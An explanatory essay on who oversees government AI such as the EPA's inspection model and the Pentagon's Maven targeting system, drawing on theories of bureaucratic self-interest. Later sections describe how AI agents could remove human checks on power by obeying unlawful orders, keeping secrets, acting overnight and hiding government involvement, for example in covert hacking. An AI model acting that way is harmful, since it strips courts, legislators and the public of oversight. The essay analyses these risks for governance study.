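# Who should oversee autonomous AI in the military and the civil service, and what if the agency in charge serves itself?

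## What autonomous AI do governments use, and who oversees it now?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing share of the work that soldiers and civil servants used to do themselves, such as choosing military targets, reading public comments and checking benefit claims. In the United States, where the public record is fullest, who is responsible for deciding where to use AI and noticing when it goes wrong depends heavily on whether the system is civilian or military.

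### A list of factories and a list of targets

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces US hazardous waste law, but it can afford to inspect only a small fraction of the sites that handle this waste. Since 2015 the E&E Lab, a research group at the University of Chicago, has worked with the EPA on software that predicts which sites are breaking the rules. Meckel's *Are Inspections Going to Waste?* describes a model built from 15 years of data and nearly 10,000 variables. EPA staff consult its estimates of each site's risk when choosing where to send inspectors.

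Those staff were sceptical at first, with some reason. The data covered only about 2% of sites, the ones inspectors had already picked, so nobody knew whether the predictions would hold for the rest. The researchers proposed a field test to compare the model's choice of sites with the EPA's usual choices. According to *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?*, the model's choices raised the rate at which inspections uncovered severe violations by 79%, compared with the 46% the researchers had predicted. E&E Lab's *Increasing Inspection Efficiency using Machine Learning* puts the gain at 82%. The EPA then adopted the model nationwide.

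People still choose the sites and carry out the visits, and EPA managers could stop using the model at any time. But nobody approves the low rankings, and a site with a low score may never be discussed.

The military example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Image-recognition models scan live satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts review the labels. A user selects a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, taking account of time, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program.

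Maven's purpose is speed. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what CSIS thinks was possible before Maven. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Its use has kept spreading, and by October the Marine Corps had opened it to all its commands, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

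So a person validates the target and a person orders the strike, but that may not amount to control. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people were working in parallel, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told lawmakers at a congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She worried that the person pressing the button often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation.

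An operator can decline a single strike, but only the Pentagon's leaders or Congress, which funds it, could stop the whole Maven programme. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg gave Maven a permanent place in the budget and ordered its oversight moved to the department's Chief Digital and AI Office, whose head, Cameron Stanley, called the system "revolutionary" that month.

### Who decides, who instructs, who checks

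An agency is a government organisation with its own task, budget and staff. It can be civilian, like the EPA, or military, like the Marine Corps. Autonomous AI is software that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. An AI agent is an autonomous AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as searching files, sending messages or running other programs.

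The EPA's model only produces predictions, so it is not an AI agent by these definitions. Maven comes closer because it links many steps between the camera and the ranked options, and because Palantir has added assistants that use large language models (the text-writing software behind chatbots) to recommend what to do next. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, though, a person still gives the order.

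Oversight here means the power both to find out what an agency does with AI and to correct or stop it. An auditor who can read every record but change nothing does not have oversight, nor does a minister who could shut down a system but doesn't know it exists.

A principal assigns a task and a delegate carries it out. When Congress gives the EPA the job of policing hazardous waste, Congress is the principal and the EPA is the delegate. When the EPA hires a contractor, it becomes a principal too. Economists call the delegate an "agent" and call the conflict between principal and delegate the principal-agent problem.

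Control of government AI involves three powers that are often conflated: deciding to deploy a system, instructing it, and checking its results. Different people can hold them. At the EPA, managers decided on deployment, and they did not agree to it until they had seen the field test. The model was instructed to predict severe violations. That instruction sounds technical, but it is a policy choice, because inspectors would go to different places if the model were built to find many small breaches, or breaches near schools. Inspections provide some of the checking, since every visit tests a prediction. People who don't run the model can check as well. In April 2026 the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog that audits and investigates it, published *Evaluation of Trends in Resource Conservation and Recovery Act State-Level Enforcement Data*, which covers sites that generate large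 quantities of hazardous waste, the same class that the model ranks.

Maven's instructions come from several groups: commanders set priorities, Palantir integrates the software, and other teams train the image models. Its predictions are also harder to check, since no inspector visits the site the next morning to see whether they were right. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, testified at the September hearing that complex systems can make it difficult to reconstruct how a recommendation came about.

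### How much there is, and how little of it is autonomous

The best official count of AI uses in civilian government is the yearly inventory compiled by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for US agencies. The inventory released in April 2026 lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Only 1,818 of these were deployed or in pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies were still developing or had already retired the rest, about half the list.

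The US government's list of AI uses grew fast, but sources disagree on the rate. Government Executive reports a 105% rise from 1,757 uses in 2024. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) gives 70%, which implies a starting point of about 2,100.

Agencies themselves class 445 of the uses as "high-impact", a legal category explained below. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of them, the Justice Department 114 and Homeland Security 55, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026).

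The Pentagon doesn't have to contribute to the inventory, so figures on its AI use come from speeches. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that 1.5 million personnel were using commercial AI tools, up from 80,000 in December 2025. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) calculates that this is about 43% of the workforce. Michael was speaking of commercial tools in general, so his figures are only a rough guide to how many people use GenAI.mil, the department's own platform for everyday AI.

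It is also hard to tell from the number of users what they do with AI. In Michael's example, AI drafts a report to Congress in five hours, a job that used to take staff 200. This use is probably mostly harmless, but such reports are one way Congress learns what the Pentagon is doing.

The inventory isn't designed to show how many of these uses are autonomous. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists the questions that agencies may have to answer, on matters such as the stage of development, the vendor and personal data. It includes a multiple-choice entry for "AI Classification", but no question about whether a person approves each step. Readers have to guess from the descriptions, which suggest that few uses are autonomous. Common entries involve summarising text, finding patterns in data, predictive modelling and chatbots, all of which normally produce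 something for a person to act on.

The EPA's own list of AI uses has 82 entries, and the only deployed use that the agency calls high-impact is ranking waste sites. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) calls the agency's adoption of AI "much more aspirational than real".

There are reasons to be cautious about this. Veterans Affairs lists a tool called "AI Behavioral Anomaly Detection w/ Automated Enforcement", and the name suggests that it acts on what it finds. OMB also lets agencies report some common uses collectively, including the management of security controls on computer systems, a job that software might do alone. Military and intelligence systems are missing altogether.

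Officials expect agencies to use more AI that can take actions. Jennifer Franks of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, told an event covered by the trade outlet MeriTalk that agencies had spent recent years asking what information AI could give them and would now have to ask what it can do. She thinks an AI agent should have less freedom the more serious the consequences of its actions.

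### The civilian rules

The present rules date from 3 April 2025, when OMB issued two memoranda. One covers purchasing and, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, aims to foster a competitive American market and track how well the products perform. The other, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), governs use and, as its title suggests, promotes AI as much as it limits it.

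Under this memorandum, every agency head must appoint a chief AI officer, who promotes AI within the agency, keeps its AI inventory and oversees its compliance with the rules on risk. The Biden administration had also required chief AI officers, but the emphasis has since changed. A White House fact sheet, quoted by MeriTalk, recast them as "change agents and AI advocates".

The stricter duties apply only to high-impact uses of AI, where the software's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A use can still be high-impact when a person makes the final decision. OMB also lists purposes it presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who qualifies for benefits.

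For such uses, the agency must test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment. It must then monitor the system, train the operators and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. People harmed by a decision should be able to get a human review and to appeal "when appropriate", and users and the public should be able to give feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to do this, and they must stop using any system that falls short.

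The list is respectable, but agencies apply it to themselves. Each agency decides whether AI is "a principal basis" for a decision. One EPA regional office is testing AI that summarises public comments and drafts replies. The EPA reasons that this AI isn't a principal basis for any decision, so the extra duties don't apply. Even for a purpose on OMB's list, an agency official can conclude in writing that a particular use isn't high-impact. The official sends that conclusion to the chief AI officer, and OMB can see it on request.

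Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive any of the duties for a particular system by finding in writing that compliance would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision and must renew it every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and normally publish a summary.

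The "independent" reviewer of an AI impact assessment works for the agency and only needs to have had no part in developing the system. Another official then formally accepts the risk, and OMB encourages agencies to choose someone who is accountable for the success of the programme that would use the AI. That official knows the work but also has the most to lose if the AI is rejected.

Civilian agencies largely oversee their own use of AI. OMB is outside the agencies, but it mostly just reads their reports, and they don't need its permission to deploy a system. Agencies also decide which inventory entries to keep from the public, although OMB forbids them to withhold an entry merely to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or embarrassment. The memorandum gives members of the public no rights of their own.

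The memorandum does not cover national security systems, which are roughly those the government uses for intelligence, for commanding forces and for weapons. Maven almost certainly counts as one. The high-impact duties still apply to the Pentagon's ordinary office software, but without an inventory, outsiders will struggle to see how well it meets them. For weapons, a 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon conducts the reviews under it.

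OMB's rules require a public entry and an impact assessment for AI that lists waste sites, but require neither for AI that lists military targets.

### Who else could do it

The candidates for a larger share of the three powers are these:

- The agency itself, acting through its managers and its chief AI officer.
- The agency's career experts, the permanent officials whom it hires for technical knowledge.
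- The president, acting through OMB and through political appointees, the senior officials whom an elected government chooses.
- Congress, which writes the laws, votes the budgets and can send in the GAO.
- The courts, when somebody brings a case.
- Inspectors general, who investigate from inside each agency.
- The developers, meaning the companies that build the AI models and set terms for their use.
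- A new agency that specialises in AI.

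## Why would a government agency pursue its own interests?

Letting agencies check their own AI, as the United States largely does, works well if officials pursue the aims the law gave them. Social scientists have argued for a century about when officials do this. Most of the arguments start from the fact that officials know more about their work than the people in charge of them do.

"The agency's interests" is shorthand for what its officials stand to gain or lose together, such as their jobs, their standing and their freedom to run the agency as they see fit.

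### Knowledge and secrecy

The German sociologist Max Weber, who died in 1920, thought that expertice gave officials enormous power over their nominal masters. In his essay on bureaucracy, reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, he described the politician dealing with trained officials as "a dilettante facing the expert". He thought it made little difference whether the master was a king, a parliament or the voters. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees to abolish serfdom, but they failed because his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

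Officials know more than the people who oversee them, and they add to this advantage by keeping what they know secret. Weber accepted that diplomats and soldiers sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, but he thought bureaucracies carried it much further than their work required. Officials also resist parliamentary investigations, because a poorly informed parliament has less power. Weber thought only businesses knew more than officials, and only in their own field, because their mistakes cost them money.

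### What officials want

Downs (1964) assumed in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* that officials act in their own interest at least part of the time. In his theory, they want power, income, prestige, security and convenience, but also to do excellent work and serve the public.

Downs, an American economist, sorted officials into five types by the weight they give to these goals:

- Climbers want promotion, or a bigger version of the job they have.
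- Conservers want to keep what they have, so they resist change.
- Zealots serve one narrow cause, as Billy Mitchell did with military aircraft.
- Advocates judge fairly inside their organisation but fight for it against outsiders.
- Statesmen care about the whole country, though they enjoy having influence too.

Zealots, advocates and statesmen all believe in something larger than themselves, so an agency full of sincere people can still pursue goals its principal doesn't share. Zealots may be the hardest officials to control, because threats to pay or promotion matter less to people with a cause.

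Downs also predicted that agencies made up of such people would each stake out a "territory" of policy and try to defend and expand it. The borders are vague, so he expected agencies to fight over them. He thought these fights were often rational, because one agency's decisions can disrupt another's work.

Officials slant the reports they send up and reinterpret the orders they pass down. These distortions often accumulate over many layers, so the people at the top may get far too rosy a picture. Senior officials know that some of what happens below them makes no sense given the agency's formal purpose. Downs argued that they therefore dread a thorough outside investigation and go to great lengths to avoid attracting one.

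He also stated as a law of oversight that any attempt to control one complex organisation tends to generate another. His examples were the Bureau of the Budget (now the Office of Management and Budget) and the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office).

### Niskanen's model, with numbers

In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), the American economist William Niskanen replaced this long list of motives with a single one, officials' desire to make their agency's total budget as large as possible. He argued that salary, perks, reputation, power and patronage all rise with the budget. Even a selfless official needs money to change things for the better. Niskanen's 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, developed the model and concluded that most agencies are too large and grow too fast.

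The simplest version assumes that the agency is the only supplier of its service and offers the legislature a fixed amount of output for a fixed total budget, which the legislature can only accept or reject. It also assumes that the agency knows how much the legislature values the service, while the legislature doesn't know what the service really costs. The legislature might ask for a smaller package, but Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that the agency then exaggerates the cost of producing less.

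Suppose an agency inspects factories, and the legislature values Q inspections at 100Q − Q²/2. The first inspection is worth about 100, and each further one is worth one less than the one before. Each inspection costs 60.

The legislature does best by buying 40 inspections, the point at which the next one is worth only what it costs. Those 40 are worth 3,200 and cost 2,400, a net gain of 800.

The agency offers 80 inspections for 4,800 instead. The legislature accepts because 80 inspections are worth exactly 4,800 to it, so it is no worse off than with none. The net gain of 800 is gone. An auditor looking for waste would find none, since each inspection does cost 60. But the agency carries out too many inspections, and the last few are worth only about 20 each.

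Now suppose, purely for illustration, that automation cuts the cost of an inspection to 20. No agency has reported such figures. The agency could cover its costs with as many as 160 inspections, but the legislature has no use for more than 100, and the total it is willing to pay falls beyond that point. So the agency asks for 100 inspections and a budget of 5,000. The work costs 2,000, and the other 3,000 is slack, money the agency can spend as it likes because the legislature can't see the true cost.

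This would look like a success to the legislature. Inspections have risen by a quarter and the budget by only 4%. The apparent cost of an inspection has dropped from 60 to 50, although the true cost has dropped by two thirds.

As the unit cost falls from 60 to 50, the agency uses the saving to expand from 80 inspections to 100. The legislature wouldn't want more than 100 even if they were free, so any saving from cutting the unit cost below 50 becomes slack. Niskanen made the same distinction between agencies short of money, which watch their costs closely, and agencies that already produce all the output they can sell, which "couldn't care less". The second kind of agency has no reason to reveal its lowest possible cost, or even to find it out. He expected a department with many products, such as the Department of Defense, to do both, saving money on some and making sure that others cost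 enough to use up the budget.

### Slack instead of size

It is odd that Niskanen's official would fight for a huge budget and then have to spend it on inspections. In 1974 two Quebec economists, Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger, proposed that officials care more about slack, the money left over beyond what the work requires, which might pay for extra staff, a gentler pace or a favourite project. Some slack is useful, since an agency with no spare capacity will struggle in an emergency.

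*The sponsor strikes back*, a University of Illinois thesis, models both kinds of official. Their choices in the inspection example look like this:

| Unit cost | Who gets their way | Inspections | Budget | True cost | Slack | Net gain to legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Legislature | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 800 |
| 60 | Official who wants the largest budget | 80 | 4,800 | 4,800 | 0 | 0 |
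| 60 | Official who wants the most slack | 40 | 3,200 | 2,400 | 800 | 0 |
| 20 | Legislature | 80 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 | 3,200 |
| 20 | Official who wants the largest budget | 100 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 20 | Official who wants the most slack | 80 | 4,800 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 0 |

An agency that delivers 80 inspections on a budget of 4,800 may be spending all of it on them, or it may be keeping two thirds. The legislature can't tell which from the budget and the number of inspections alone, so it has to find out what an inspection costs the agency.

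In *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, Niskanen (1975) named Migué and Bélanger among the critics who had most changed his views, and he came to accept that the discretionary part of the budget matters more than the total. In a 1996 reassessment of his work, he called the framework of his 1971 book clearly incomplete.

The take-it-or-leave-it offer is at least as doubtful as the motive. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, points out that Niskanen's result holds only if the agency can charge its sponsor the full value of every unit. Real legislatures haggle, hold hearings and commission audits. Miller and Moe modelled the relationship as a bargain in 1983 and found that officials who want bigger budgets don't necessarily cause overproduction. How the legislature organises itself and oversees the agency matters more.

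*The sponsor strikes back* concludes that a sponsor can also get a better deal by understating how much it wants the service, or by publicly committing itself to want less. Suppose the legislature in the example convinces the agency that the first inspection is worth only 80. At a unit cost of 60, an agency seeking the largest budget then offers 40 inspections for 2,400, which is what the legislature would have chosen.

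Niskanen at first treated legislators as passive. The Monkey Cage's *The synergy of practice and theory* (2013) notes that his 1971 book later treated them as having interests of their own. A committee full of members whose districts depend on an agency may be happy to overpay it.

### Do officials gain from bigger budgets?

If officials push for bigger budgets to enrich themselves, their pay should rise when their agency grows. Johnson and Libecap (1989), in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, tested this on a random sample of white-collar federal employees and found no significant positive relationship between agency growth and salaries. Civil service rules shield most of these employees from changes in their agency's staffing and funding, so they have little personal stake in whether it grows or shrinks.

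That is strong evidence against the crudest version of the theory, but it doesn't rule out other rewards, such as status or a better job after leaving government. Pay does differ between agencies, but in *Wage Determination in the Federal Government*, Borjas connects the differences to politics, finding higher wages in agencies that serve small, well-organised groups.

Senior officials don't seem especially keen on spending. In a 1996 survey by the political scientist Julie Dolan, fewer than 10% of senior federal executives wanted more money for Social Security, compared with 47% of the public. Government Executive (2002) reports that the survey covered 15 programmes and that the executives favoured spending more than the public did on only two, the environment and foreign aid. But the questions were about broad areas of government, and officials who oppose spending elsewhere may still want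 more for their own agency. At state level, *From Maximizing to Minimizing* (Arapis and Bowling, 2020) argues that officials' budget preferences are far more varied than the budget-maximising theory allows.

The budget figures are harder to interpret. *The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collects studies of how public employees vote, what they believe, what their unions achieve and how budgets turn out. In his chapter, *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, Kiewiet (1991) cites an estimate that rising public demand explains only about half of the growth of the public sector. Ambitious officials could have caused the rest, but so could politicians, lobby groups or the rising cost of providing services. An unexplained remainder in a statistical model is weak evidence for any of these causes.

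### Better work instead of more money

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy (1985) thought the economists had misread what "budget" means to an official. In *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, he separated the money an agency spends on itself from the money that passes through it. A pensions department may handle billions, but most of that goes to pensioners and doesn't benefit the staff. Campaigning for a bigger budget also takes effort, and a single official's effort rarely decides the outcome.

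He gave an example from British public housing. In 1966–67, at the height of the building boom, architects employed by local councils designed only half of the new homes, and private firms and contractors designed the rest. By 1973 the programme had shrunk by half, but the council architects' share had risen to 75%. In Birmingham they had gone from drafting contracts and supervising other people's work to designing most of the houses themselves, so their jobs had become more interesting even though the budget had fallen.

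Dunleavy later developed this into a theory of "bureau-shaping". According to this theory, senior officials want high-status work close to ministers. They therefore reorganise their departments to keep the policy advice and hand dull or troublesome tasks to somebody else, and may happily accept a budget cut.

After 1988, British governments moved routine work out of Whitehall departments into separate executive agencies, a reform that seemed to fit the theory perfectly. Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, tested the theory using interviews with 77 serving and retired senior officials, and it did poorly. Politicians had driven the reform, many officials enjoyed management, and the most senior ones did more of it after the reform. Officials' accounts of their own motives years later may be unreliable, but the larger role of politicians is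 a serious problem for the theory. Marsh and colleagues still considered the theory an improvement on budget maximising.

### Territory, reputation and blame

James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads often value autonomy more than money. He meant having a task that is clearly theirs, with few rivals and few people able to interfere. He advised executives who want autonomy to take on work that nobody else does, fight off organisations that try to do their agency's work, distrust joint ventures, and turn down tasks that would make enemies or stray from the core mission.

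Wilson differs from Niskanen in the last part of that advice, because Niskanen would expect an agency to accept any task that comes with funding. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI until 1972, kept it out of drug enforcement for decades. The work would have brought money and staff, but it would also have exposed his agents to bribes and put the bureau's reputation at risk.

Daniel Carpenter of Harvard centred his theory on reputation. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), he traced how the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture gained independence that no statute had granted them in the decades around 1900. They became unusually competent and won support from many different groups, until politicians found it politically damaging to refuse them.

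Researchers can also test statistically whether agencies act to protect their reputations. Carpenter's 2002 study of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the agency approved drugs faster when the diseases they treated received more press coverage and had wealthier patient groups. This pattern could reflect concern for the agency's public standing or responsiveness to patients, and the two are hard to separate.

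Officials also serve their own interests by avoiding blame. The officials Downs described feared investigations, and Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, catalogued the ways officials avoid blame in *The Blame Game* (2011). They can manage how events are presented, pass a risky task to somebody else, or follow a fixed procedure so that no decision looks like anyone's choice. The last two methods explain why a software system might appeal to an anxious manager even if it saves no money.

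Research casts less doubt on territory, autonomy and avoiding blame as motives than on personal gain from bigger budgets, partly because they are harder to test. Economists could check the link between growth and pay against payroll records, whereas the evidence for territory comes mostly from histories of particular agencies that historians chose to write about. Still, these motives explain things that budget maximising can't, such as an agency turning down work.

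### Do good motives solve the problem?

Many people enter government because they want to be useful. James Perry and Lois Wise named this "public service motivation" in 1990, and Perry later devised a questionnaire to measure it, with items on compassion, self-sacrifice and commitment to the public interest. Much of the research that followed relies on officials describing themselves, which encourages flattering answers. Experiments are more convincing. In a 2013 trial by Nicola Bellé, Italian nurses assembled surgical kits for medical staff in a former war zone. Nurses who met a person the kits would help worked better, and the effect was larger among those with strong public service motivation.

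So the motive is real and affects how hard people work, but it may not keep them faithful to the law. *Contracts Offered by Bureaucrats*, a theoretical paper, simply assumes that an official with more intrinsic motivation drifts less from the intended policy. That is plausible for an official who might otherwise be lazy, but wrong for Downs's zealot, whose motivation causes the drift.

### Agency drift

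Agency drift occurs when an agency pursues aims other than those the law gave it. A legislature may see exactly what the agency is doing and still be unable to stop it.

Suppose the strictness of a pollution rule is measured from 0 to 100. The House of Representatives wants 40, the Senate wants 60, and they pass a law meant to set it at 50. The agency's staff prefer 58, so they enforce the law at 58. The House would prefer 50, but restoring it takes a new law, and the Senate prefers 58 to 50. The agency can choose any level from 40 to 60 without being overruled, because any change from there would make one chamber worse off. If it chose 70, both chambers would prefer 60 and could pass a law to overrule it. A president's veto can widen the range in which the agency is safe.

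In 1989, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that Congress would do better to limit agency drift in advance, through the procedures it writes into statutes, because punishing an agency afterwards is slow and often impossible. Their 1987 article, *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, explains how this could work. An agency that must announce a planned rule, accept comments and give its reasons can't surprise Congress with a finished policy. The groups that the law was meant to help also get a warning and time to complain to their representatives.

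The burden of proof matters even more. A drug company has to show the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Under the original Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA had to show that a chemical was dangerous before restricting it. Congress determined much of the outcome by choosing who had to prove what, so officials with identical motives would ban far more under the drug law than under the chemicals law.

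The evidence for this theory is mixed. Steven Balla tested it in 1998 on a reform of the fees that Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, pays to doctors. Congress had meant the reform to help some doctors at the expense of others, but the agency was no more responsive to comments from the doctors it was meant to help. The procedures also have large gaps. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how US agencies make rules, exempts military functions, contracts and internal management from its requirement to give notice and take comments. Agencies can therefore often skip public comment when they buy software to help their staff make decisions.

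### The case for some independence

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that some of the gap between politicians and officials, treated so far as a fault to correct, is valuable. Besides carrying out laws, a civil service provides what they call stewardship. It keeps the state running between elections, plans beyond them, and steadies governments that move too far in one direction. On this view, slowness and even budget maximising are partly desirable.

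Schmitz and Bryson also think it helps that officials differ from one another. Among thousands of people with different consciences, somebody will question a bad instruction or report it. They worry that replacing many of those people with AI would remove this protection.

Weber observed that a well-ordered bureaucracy will work for anyone who gains control of it. An enemy that occupies a country need only replace the top officials, and the rest carry on. A perfectly obedient civil service would have no agency drift, but it would serve a lawless government as smoothly as a lawful one.

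But Weber's story of the Prussian serfs suggests the opposite. Frederick was entitled to issue his decrees, and the officials who blocked them kept people in bondage. They probably thought they were being sensible. Officials who resist an order nearly always believe they are protecting something, but they are poor judges of whether it is the law, their own convictions or their jurisdiction. Their independence protects the law only when they can identify the law that the order would break and someone outside the agency, usually a court, can decide whether they are right.

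## Whose interests does an agency's AI serve?

Replacing an official with software also removes the official's motives. Some of those motives led agencies to pad budgets and hide mistakes, and some, often the same ones, kept governments within the law. For example, an official who fears prosecution may hide an error but may also refuse to commit a crime.

### What people did besides their jobs

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) describe four checks on a president that exist only because humans carry out the orders. They mainly have in mind AI agents that can do any computer task as well as a human expert, but they think many of the risks could arise with systems that already exist or are in development.

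An official who receives an unlawful order has several reasons to refuse. The law protects federal employees from punishment for declining to break it, obeying could lead to prosecution under a later president, and the official may find the order repugnant. Software has none of these reasons by default, and threats can't supply them. Schmitz and Bryson explain that people respond to penalties because they value their liberty, rank and limited time, whereas an operator can delete whatever makes a program respond to a penalty. A developer could train a model to refuse unlawful instructions, but somebody has to decide to do that, and the customer may not want it.

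People inside the government have also exposed its secrets, including the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq and the surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. O'Keefe and colleagues attribute these disclosures to conscience, although grudges and rivalry probably contribute too. Governments will build their AI to keep secrets, so officials may prefer to give it their most controversial work.

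If each person who knows about an abuse has a 2% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, a leak is 98% likely when 200 people are involved. Halving the staff lowers that only to 87%, but with five people left it falls to 10%. Refusal stops an order only when many people refuse or the one who refuses is hard to replace, because otherwise a manager can give the objector's work to somebody else.

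Software can at least keep a complete record of what it did, which human conspirators rarely do. But Schmitz and Bryson point out that digital systems don't automatically keep such records or prevent people from altering them. And unlike a whistleblower, who comes forward unasked, a log helps only people who have access to it and think to check it.

The third check is delay. A court can prevent unlawful action only if a case reaches it in time, and human government is slow. Fear of blame makes it slower, since cautious officials want legal advice and a superior's signature before they act. If an agency decided to cancel 50,000 permits illegally, twenty clerks who each sent 100 letters a day would need five weeks, long enough for somebody in the first batch to find a lawyer and a judge. An AI agent could send every letter overnight. The victims could then only seek a remedy, and O'Keefe and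 colleagues note that remedies are hard to get from the federal government and may not repair the harm.

Victims must also know who acted before they can seek a remedy. People can usually tell whether someone is a federal officer, although immigration officers have recently begun wearing masks. But an AI agent working online could hide its connection to the government entirely, for example while hacking a rival politician. Fear of being named and held responsible restrains officials, and that fear disappears when nobody can trace the act.

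O'Keefe and colleagues base their argument on incentives and well-known scandals. They don't say how often officials refuse unlawful orders, and nobody can count the abuses that never leaked. They also accept that a more capable executive would bring real benefits, and officials' resistance isn't always admirable, as Weber's story of the Prussian serfs shows. But all four checks depend on people who have a conscience or something to lose, and software has neither unless somebody builds in a substitute.

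### A stronger agency

If front-line officials can no longer resist, power passes to whoever instructs the software, most obviously the agency's own management. Schmitz and Bryson describe how earlier computer systems moved discretion from many front-line officials to a few system designers and data analysts. A caseworker who used to make allowances for a hard case may find that the program has no option for doing so. Head office gains control over the field offices even if nobody outside the agency gains anything.

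The agency can also become harder to control from outside. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) draws on earlier research into a dilemma of delegation. A principal wants a capable delegate, but a delegate who knows far more than the principal is hard to monitor or overrule. Legislators who question an automated decision have to understand the software as well as the policy, and in defence, secrecy makes this even harder. If the agency has laid off the people who used to do the work by hand, legislators cannot quickly return to the old method. And if only the agency knows what the automated work costs, it can keep the savings as surplus budget.

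All this assumes that the agency understands its own system. Wuttke and colleagues observe that in the standard theory the principal dictates terms to the delegate, whereas governments often have to accept what AI vendors offer. An agency that has lost its own experts may struggle to renegotiate or leave, and is then as weak in dealing with its vendor as Congress is in dealing with the agency.

Career officials could also lose influence because their advantage over politicians depends on what they know. Once an AI system holds that knowledge, anyone who can query the system, possibly including the White House, gains the same advantage.

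### A president in every office

American lawyers have argued for two centuries about the "unitary executive", the theory that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. The Supreme Court has moved a long way towards this view. On 29 June 2026 it voted six to three to strike down a law that let presidents dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The decision overruled a 1935 precedent, although Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* notes that the Federal Reserve is still protected.

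Eight months before that ruling, Rozenshtein (2025) argued in a lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, that the real limits on presidents were never mainly legal. The executive branch has nearly three million employees, and even a diligent president can attend to perhaps 20 or 30 issues. Harry Truman predicted that his successor, the former general Dwight Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen".

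Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, thinks AI could change that. He describes five mechanisms. Four expand what presidents can do: permanent emergencies, automated enforcement, mass persuasion and secret military AI. The fifth, using AI as a "cognitive proxy" for the president, gives presidents control over how the government carries out their decisions.

The White House would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts to predict what the president would want. Agencies would run their memos and recommendations through the model. It would also produce opinions on matters the president had never considered, for example by checking a rule on wetlands permits against the administration's energy policy. From time to time, staff would show the president a sample of the model's decisions and use the president's corrections to keep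 it accurate.

The effect could be largest in routine decisions about individuals, such as benefit claims and customs fees. In a conversation with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, Rozenshtein guessed that these make up 99% of what the executive branch does by volume. He suggested that a model could score every asylum application and that a president could tune it to approve more of them or none, which would remove the need to persuade asylum officers.

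Rozenshtein's closest real example is rather thin. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, sent mass emails to federal employees. In his lecture, Rozenshtein described DOGE using a Meta language model to sort the replies and judge whose work was critical. He told Goldsmith that December that he didn't know how far the effort had got.

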